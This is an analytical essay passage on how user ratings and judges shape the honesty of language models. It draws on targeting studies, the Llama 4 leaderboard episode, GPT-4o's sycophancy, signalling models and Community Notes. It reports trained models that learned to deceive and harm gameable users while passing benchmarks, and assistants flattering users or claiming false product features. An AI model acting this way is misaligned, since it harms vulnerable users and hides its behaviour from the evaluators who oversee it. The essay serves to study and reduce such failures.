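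Benchmarks didn't reveal the targeting either. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The test questions didn't include a vulnerable user's profile, so they never triggered the behavior. Real conversations would reveal only slightly more, because a random sample of 100 would include about two gameable users, and about 13% of such samples would include none.

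Nobody knows how common such users are among real people. Williams and colleagues say that their simulated ratings aren't representative and that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They wanted to show that targeting can emerge. They found similar harmful behavior when they trained larger models from the Gemma-2 family.

### A second study with more models

Targeting is less automatic than that experiment suggests. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the same settings and trained 11 models, the largest 28 times the size of the smallest. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

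In the therapy setting, larger models tended to show less of this selective harm. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did less harm than every smaller one. But larger models tended to do more harm in two other settings. The correlation was +0.81 when users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and +0.72 for political questions, where harm meant echoing the user's views.

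To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting in stages to make it more like therapy. The original prompt described a general chatbot, and the only clue that a user was gameable was an approval-seeking tone. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive link with size. The results resembled those for therapy only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability outright and removed the differences in tone. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle clues.

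Chat models with 7 billion parameters did little or no harm in the therapy setting because of their safety training. Two models of the same size without that training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models.

Both teams trained models on replies the models had just written (on-policy training), but they chose the examples differently. Williams and colleagues took the best and worst of 160 conversations that began with different prompts, so a single rare harmful reply could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model had to produce harmful replies fairly often to learn from them. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this preserves some of the protection from safety training. That is plausible, but they didn't train the same models with both methods, so they haven't isolated the method's effect.

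In both of the new study's advice settings, asking the user questions also raised the rating, so a model could please a gameable user without encouraging the habit. A developer might therefore prevent some targeting by making sure that harmless replies can score as high as harmful ones.

Testing a model before training won't reliably show whether it will later exploit users. One model with 4 billion parameters treated gameable users and other users the same before training, but afterward it treated gameable users worse than the two smaller models in the same family did. Half the users were gameable, so this study doesn't retest the claim about a 2% minority.

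### Two versions of Llama 4

A developer can also give judges and readers different models. In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and entered an "experimental" version of it on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The experimental version ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the released version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

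In a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules wasn't what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in these comparisons.

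LMArena then tested the released version, and the newsletter AiNews reported that it ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta replied that it often explores different variants of its models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*.

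People who downloaded Maverick could therefore learn little from the voters' approval about the model they were getting. Meta had labeled its entry as experimental, but many users assumed that it matched the public release. The votes don't show that the released model was less truthful, because voters were choosing the reply they preferred, and a friendly style may have influenced them as much as accuracy did.

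The leaderboard's rules also let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one voters liked best, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the Llama 4 release. If 27 equally good versions were each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

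A developer can also train a model directly on the voters' taste. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They recommend that LMArena publish every score and limit how many private versions each company can test.

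Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, even if the developer releases exactly the model that the evaluators examined.

### Honest messages to people who do not matter

The simulated therapist was honest with most users because those users rewarded honesty. In *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019), another reason to be honest with most people is that it makes the lies told to the others more believable.

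Suppose a politician is either good or bad for the voters. The voters think there is a 40% chance that she is good, and each will vote for her only if they come to think the chance is above 50%. She can send each voter a private message. If she is good, she tells everyone so. If she is bad, she tells a randomly chosen bare majority that she is good and tells the rest the truth.

A voter who hears "good" may be one of those she is deceiving. But voters always hear it from a good politician and only about half the time from a bad one, so the chance that she is good rises to

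$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 57\%.$$

Everyone who hears "good" votes for her, and she always wins. Telling the other voters the truth doesn't hurt her chances, because she doesn't need their votes.

The strategy informs individual voters but makes the election less likely to produce the right result. Without messages, everyone would vote against her and be right 60% of the time. With the messages, about 70% of individual votes are right on average, but she wins every election, which is the right result only 40% of the time.

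Salcedo assumes that all voters start with the same beliefs and preferences and don't see one another's messages. The politician needs a certain number of votes, from any voters, and in the main model she wants to win whether she is good or bad. Voters understand her strategy but don't know whether she has targeted them. If they compared messages, they would discover the lie, because only a bad politician tells different voters different things.

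#### When every vote could matter

Private messages are much less useful in the committee model of Du and colleagues, where public messages always serve the proposer at least as well. Everyone sees what kind of investigation she chooses, but only she sees the result, and nothing forces her to report it truthfully. She gives up something to make a proposal. Members vote at the same time, and each has a small chance of voting at random.

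That chance of a random vote explains much of the difference from the election. The proposer can never be certain of having enough support, so she always wants one more vote. If voters in the election sometimes voted at random too, a bad politician would gain by telling everyone she was good, so her messages would lose their credibility.

Du and colleagues give a numerical example in which public messages do strictly better. The state is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1, and the project needs a vote from one of two members. If it goes ahead, the proposer gains the state, member A gains the state minus 0.6, and member B gains 0.4 minus the state. So A accepts if the expected state is at least 0.6, and B accepts if it is at most 0.4. Du and colleagues assume that random votes and the cost of proposing are negligible.

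In public, the proposer can use an investigation that returns "middle" for states from 0.15 to 0.65 and "outer" for all other positive states. The average state is 0.4 after "middle", so B accepts, and 0.6 after "outer", so A accepts. Every project that benefits her goes ahead, and she earns 0.25 on average.

Neither member could believe her if she reported the result in private. Her best option is an investigation that shows only whether the state is above 0.2. The average state above that point is 0.6, so A accepts. But she has to give up projects with states between 0 and 0.2, and her average payoff falls to 0.24.

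"Better" here means better for the proposer, not more honest or better for the members. A and B each lose 0.05 on average when messages are public. When messages are private, A breaks even and B loses 0.08, so their combined loss is slightly smaller.

A model rewarded for every thumbs-up is more like the proposer than the politician, because each additional satisfied user increases its reward. A hotel with 50 rooms left and a thousand people asking its chatbot about them is more like the politician. The hotel needs to persuade only some of them, so it would lose little by answering the rest honestly, and doing so could make its sales pitch more credible. But both papers are purely theoretical, and neither shows that a trained model would learn this strategy.

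### Tailoring and dishonesty

Adapting an answer to its reader is often helpful. Suppose a child and a pharmacist both ask why Grandma shouldn't take aspirin with her blood thinner. The child might hear that both medicines make it harder for a cut to stop bleeding. The pharmacist might get an explanation of platelets and clotting factors. The answers differ, but both readers learn why the combination is risky.

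To tell tailoring from dishonesty, we can imagine showing each reader the other's answer in words she understands and explaining why the two differ. If she would then change her mind about her own question or make a different choice, her own answer misled her or withheld something. If she would only learn more detail, the answers differed only in presentation.

The answer given to the child passes this test, since the answer given to the pharmacist adds detail to what she already believes. Giving a patient with stomach ulcers a stronger warning than a healthy patient also passes. The warnings differ because the risks differ, and once each patient knows that, neither has a reason to change her decision. The chatbot's encouragement of the gambler fails the test. He would find out that other people with the same problem were told to stop, and that the difference had nothing to do with his chances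 of winning. A well-off customer who was offered only the expensive sponsored flight would also learn something useful from the answer given to a poorer customer.

Because honesty isn't the only thing that matters, the test doesn't settle whether withholding something is wrong. A child who asks about a parent's illness may get an answer that leaves out how likely the parent is to die. By the working definition, that answer is less honest toward the child than what an adult would hear, but it may be kinder. A model can at least avoid creating a false belief by telling the child that there is more to know and which adult can explain it.

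An auditor can run a version of this test by sending a model pairs of prompts that differ only in what they reveal about the reader, but it is hard to know which details to vary. An auditor who tried age, income and education would miss a model that gave bad advice to people who like red. Williams and colleagues compare such a model to one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behavior, except that here users' ratings create the trigger without anyone intending it. The developer can search its training conversations for details that went with harmful but highly rated replies, but outside auditors usually don't have those conversations.

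## Several judges at once

A developer who worries that one group of judges is biased can add another. Whether this makes a model's answers more honest depends on which way each group is biased, and the addition can help one reader while hurting another.

In a variant of the earlier example, the manufacturer's model publishes one recommended daily dose for everybody, and the best dose depends on the drug, not the patient. The manufacturer profits from patients who pay full price, so it wants them to take 0.12 more than the best dose. It loses money on the tablets it supplies to a charity, so it wants the charity's patients to take 0.12 less. If either group were the only audience, a credible recommendation could reveal only which of two intervals contained the best dose.

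When both groups read the same recommendation, exaggerating no longer helps. If they believe an exact figure and the model adds $\Delta$ to it, the manufacturer's total loss is

$$(\Delta - 0.12)^2 + (\Delta + 0.12)^2 = 2\Delta^2 + 0.0288.$$

This is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero, so the model scores best by reporting the true dose, and both groups can believe it.

### Two biases act like their average

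Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) proved a general version of this result in *How to talk to multiple audiences*. Under conditions set out below, public talk to two receivers reveals exactly as much as talk to a single receiver whose bias is the average of theirs. They assign the biases to the receivers instead of the sender, but only the gap between the sender and each receiver matters.

With squared losses, the proof takes one line. Both groups read the same recommendation and take the same dose $a$. If the best dose is $\omega$, the biases are $b_1$ and $b_2$, and their average is $\bar b$, the manufacturer's total loss is

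$$(a-\omega-b_1)^2 + (a-\omega-b_2)^2 = 2(a-\omega-\bar b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1-b_2)^2.$$

No recommendation can change the last term, so the model's reward depends only on how close the dose is to $\omega + \bar b$, as it would with one group and a bias of $\bar b$.

The table applies this to four pairs of biases.

| Biases | What each group learns alone | What both learn together |
|---|---|---|
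| 0.12 and −0.12 | Two intervals; two intervals | The exact dose |
| 0 and 0.12 | The exact dose; two intervals | Three intervals |
| 0 and 0.5 | The exact dose; nothing | Nothing |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | Nothing; nothing | The exact dose |

When the biases are 0 and 0.12, the average is 0.06 and the cut-points are at 0.093 and 0.427. The model becomes more honest toward the group with the conflict of interest when the unbiased group is added, and that group's average loss falls from 0.035 to 0.019. The unbiased group used to learn the exact dose and lose nothing, but the model is now less honest toward it and it loses 0.019 as well. The total loss for the two groups rises slightly, from 0.035 to 0.038.

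Goltsman and Pavlov give the last two rows as examples of subversion and mutual discipline. They would class the pair 0.12 and −0.12 as communication with both, because each group already learns something in private.

Complete honesty requires the biases to cancel exactly, but a small average bias does little harm. For example, biases of 0.12 and −0.10 average 0.01, which allows seven intervals and removes 96% of the loss patients would suffer with no information.

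#### When the average is the right summary

The result also holds for losses that aren't squared, as long as the sender's loss is the same function of distance for both receivers and rises more and more steeply with distance. The total loss is then symmetric around the average bias, so the sender ranks actions by their distance from that average.

The form of the loss matters more when one group counts for more than the other. With squared losses, the sender acts as if facing one receiver whose bias is the weighted average of the receivers' biases. Goltsman and Pavlov note that this fails for other loss functions unless the weights are equal. In an earlier version of the paper, *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (2008), they note that with squared losses the weighted average works for any number of receivers.

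As in Farrell and Gibbons's model, neither receiver's choice may affect the other, and both must start with the same beliefs.

The same algebra applies when two judges score one patient's dose, such as a manufacturer that wants it slightly high and an insurer that wants it slightly low. If their scores count equally, the model has the same incentives as it would with a single judge whose bias is the average of theirs. Sending each answer to one of the two judges at random gives the same expected reward, and so the same incentives.

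A developer who knew the judges' biases could choose weights that cancel them. Biases of 0.12 and −0.04 cancel if the judge with the smaller bias gets three times the weight. If that judge's bias were really −0.02, the weighted average would be 0.015, which still allows six intervals. The harder problem is that developers seldom know even the direction of a bias, and no choice of weights can cancel biases that are all in the same direction.

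### The GPT-4o update as subversion

OpenAI believes that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o weakened the main reward signal. It had added users' clicks to the reward, and says these can favor agreeable answers. This was subversion if the old reward supported honesty, the clicks alone would not have, and the two combined did not.

The update also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

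Suppose, for example, that the original reward scores an honest answer 10 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces this gap by 4. The honest answer still scores 6 points higher after any one change and 2 points higher after any two. After all three, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

#### What the tests missed

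The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

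The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between paired answers, and usage. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks would probably do well in the trial whether or not its answers were true. The expert testers were more independent, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight.

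After restoring the older model, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception block a launch even when users responded well. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to collect and use feedback in a way that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Like the delayed ratings in the simulated market, this could help when users eventually discover that an answer was wrong, but it would help less with flattery they never recognize.

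#### Where the comparison is loose

The clicks are a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much they contributed, because the company hasn't published an experiment that removes only the clicks and its rollback reversed every change at once. OpenAI also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, subversion also happens when everyone hears the same message. Sycophancy is closer to private talk, because a sycophantic AI can tell one user that his business plan is brilliant and tell another, who doubts the same plan, that she is right to worry. Memory makes this easier by giving the AI more clues about the reader. So the update may have violated two of the six premises, by giving weight to readers' reactions and by letting answers depend more on the reader.

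ChatGPT's users also differed from the receivers in the theory, who stop believing the sender when honesty breaks down. The users didn't know that clicks had gained influence over the answers, so many could have kept believing what ChatGPT told them.

### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Meta's work on chat characters describes in more detail what can go wrong with users' signals. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predictions of whether a user would keep chatting and of whether the user would give a thumbs-up both correlated highly with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences. They still concluded that models of users' signals were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

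One reason was when users gave a thumbs-up. They often gave it at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so a model could raise its predicted score by being flattering. Nie and colleagues link this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the early clarifying question that led to it, so the predictor scored long answers higher than questions. When a patient asks about a painkiller, though, the most useful reply may be to ask whether they take a blood thinner.

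The predictor could also score well by recognizing the kind of chat, without assessing the reply. Different uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, had different proportions of positive clicks. The predictor also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

These problems arise because a click measures several things besides the quality of the answer, so they can occur even when users don't prefer falsehoods. A high average correlation between clicks and annotators' preferences offers limited protection, because training pushes the model toward replies that score well, including those on which clicks and annotators' preferences diverge.

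Meta saw a related failure in version 12 of its model. A reward model based on user traffic scored the new version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but one based on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth fell 2.9%. Both reward models seem to have learned from annotators' rankings, so the failure isn't direct evidence about clicks, though Nie and colleagues cite it as a reason for caution.

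Meta afterward tried to keep these win rates below 65% and treated a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. Comparing the two judges exposed a problem that averaging them would have hidden, because the average of 70.7% and 43.7% is 57.2%, which looks healthy. Meta was trying to increase engagement, but a developer could use the same comparison to look for dishonesty.

### Raters who usually disagree

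Mutual discipline is a reason to choose judges with opposing temptations. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does something close to this. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, to add context to posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

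A left-leaning rater may be tempted to approve a weak note that embarrasses a conservative politician, and a right-leaning rater may be tempted to reject a sound one. The temptations reverse when the politician is on the left. Most people on X never rate a note, but they see the same text the raters saw, so the raters' interests can protect these readers if the raters reward true notes.

The scoring method separates how good a note is from how well it suits a particular audience. In its simplest form, it predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

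$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is, and $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score. The method estimates viewpoints from past ratings, but in practice $f_u$ closely follows political leaning.

Suppose 80% of raters lean right. Every right-leaning rater gives one note a 1 and every left-leaning rater gives it a 0, while a second note averages 0.7 with both groups. A simple average would rank the first note higher, at 0.8, because the larger group favors it. The scoring method attributes the first note's split ratings to slant and gives it a baseline of only 0.5, so the second note ranks higher.

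#### AI-written notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people decide which ones appear. Human and AI notes would enter the same pool, and raters' criticisms would also help train the AI writers. X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

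The AI notes had fairly broad appeal. In a model that allowed for differences between notes and raters, they scored 0.098 higher than human notes with centrist raters and 0.095 higher with left-leaning raters, but only about 0.012 higher with right-leaning raters. The advantage also shrank toward both political extremes.

A smaller share of the AI notes appeared on X (13.07%, compared with 18.02% of the human notes), perhaps partly because they often came later. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came earlier. The human notes collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22), and the scoring method pulls notes with few ratings toward a score of zero.

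To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored higher on average, 0.21 compared with 0.18. Slightly more of them passed the threshold for appearing, but that difference could be due to chance.

X's own AI writer operates on a much larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in June 2026 the AI writer wrote 52% of the notes that raters selected as helpful, using only 22% of all ratings.

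The raters influence nearly every stage of this writer's work. The writer uses a version of the Grok language model that SpaceXAI trained further on Community Notes data. Other models predict which posts will get a helpful note, pick the best of several drafts and discard those that raters would probably reject. After publication, the writer deletes notes whose early ratings look poor.

Raters also determine how many notes an AI writer may publish. X calculates a hit rate by subtracting the number of notes rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful, then dividing by all the writer's recent notes, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers' average rates imply a hit rate of about 1.4%, so an AI writer needs a much higher rate than the average human writer to publish on a large scale.

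### Approval across groups and truth

A false note can pass if neither side objects to it. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters are biased in opposite directions about an election, but probably not about the safe dose of a painkiller. If neither group has the medical knowledge to check a claim, requiring both to approve it may add little protection.

How much a second group of judges adds depends on whether the two groups miss the same errors. Suppose each group would reject 60% of false notes. If their mistakes are independent, 16% of false notes get past both groups, but if they miss exactly the same notes, 40% do.

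Some evidence suggests that approved notes are usually accurate. A study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study predates AI writers and covers a subject with many authoritative sources. An AI writer trained on approval may also learn to write false notes that raters like, much as the shopping assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have.

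X's entry test for AI writers wouldn't catch many of these, because none of its three checks shows whether the linked source supports the note. The test checks that links open, that notes aren't abusive and that they resemble notes raters have found helpful. The model behind the last check predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

Li and Bakker's results fit both explanations of cross-group approval. Raters' tags suggest they found the AI notes more neutral in language, which could make a note inoffensive without making it true. The tags also suggest that the AI notes cited better sources. The AI advantage was larger for posts about health and conspiracy theories than for posts about AI-generated content, where it was small or absent. Both findings are what one would expect if good evidence wins approval. But the study didn't check whether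 the notes were true.

Requiring approval from both groups could hide true information even if every approved note were accurate. A note that one side rejects doesn't appear, however well supported it is, and readers may take its absence as a sign that the post is sound. To measure how often inaccurate notes appear and accurate ones don't, researchers could have experts check a random sample of AI notes, including those that never appeared, without telling the experts how raters had voted.

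### When saying nothing pleases everyone

When judges have opposed interests, a sender can also benefit from revealing nothing. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a boss who wants to keep both candidates for a promotion does better by revealing nothing, even when he could be honest in public.

Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of promotion. Compared with leaving, staying is worth 3 more to a candidate who will get the job and 1 less to one who won't, so each stays if she thinks her chance is above 25%. The boss's payoff falls by 5 if the candidate he has chosen leaves, and by 2 if the other one does.

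In private, he would tell each candidate that the job was hers, so neither could believe him. In public, he loses 2 if he names the right candidate, because the other leaves, and 5 if he names the wrong one. An honest public announcement is therefore credible, an effect called mutual discipline. But if he says nothing, both stay and he loses nothing.

The game is incoherent, because each candidate stays as if she were the one who would be promoted. In the notation of the two-audience model, this happens when the probability $\pi$ of the first state lies between

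$$\frac{x_2}{x_1+x_2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{y_2}{y_1+y_2}.$$

With the numbers above, that range is from 25% to 75%.

Outside that range, the game is coherent and the boss no longer wants to stay silent. If everyone thinks the first candidate has a 90% chance of being his choice, the second will leave unless she hears good news. When she is his choice, he loses 5 by staying silent and 2 by telling the truth, so he wants to speak. In an incoherent game, Farrell and Gibbons expect that he might refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make meaningless statements in private.

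This is one possible explanation for evasive answers from language models. If two groups of raters disagree about a question, an answer like "experts see merit in several views" may satisfy both, while a clear answer would annoy one of them.

Other explanations for the evasion are just as plausible. A model may lack the information, or its developers may have told raters to reward caution, as OpenAI did before InstructGPT hedged about what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. Researchers could test these explanations by training copies of the same model on questions with settled answers, one with raters who agree about the answers and one with raters who don't. If disagreement among raters causes the evasion, it should increase only in the second copy.

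### Averaging scores or requiring agreement

A developer who wants to avoid evasive answers also has to decide how to combine the judges' scores. Suppose group B dislikes the true answer to a question, and raters in both groups score three possible answers out of 10. The developer could require agreement by using the lower of the two groups' scores as the reward.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average, equal groups | Average, 70% in group B | Lower score |
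|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| False | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Evasive | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

When the groups are the same size, averaging favors the true answer because group A supports it more strongly than group B dislikes it. When group B supplies 70% of the raters, averaging favors the false answer. Requiring agreement prevents this regardless of group size, but it favors the evasive answer.

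Evasion wins here only because both groups tolerate it. If raters marked an answer down for failing to address the question, both groups might score the evasive answer 3. The true answer would then win under the agreement rule, though the false one would still win under averaging with 70% of raters in group B. Community Notes has some protection against evasion, because raters can mark a vague note as unhelpful and X's screening model predicts whether they will think a note addresses the post's claims.

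The agreement rule still depends on how group B scores an unwelcome truth. If group B gave the true answer a 1 instead of a 4, the false answer would have the higher minimum score. With equal groups, the true answer's average would fall to 5, the same as the false answer's. Whether the reward uses the minimum or the average, a group that strongly dislikes a truth can stop the reward from favoring it.

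Nie and colleagues tested the value of agreement among annotators doing the same task. Three annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair. A reward model trained only on unanimous choices predicted other unanimous choices 70.9% of the time. A model trained on a single annotator's choice for each pair did just as well, at 71.0%. The untrained model was right 66.8% of the time.

Agreement mattered more for testing. When the test used single annotators' choices, disagreements between annotators hid the improvement from training on unanimous choices. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Three annotators with the same job and guidelines may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence of truth than agreement between people with opposite reasons to be wrong.
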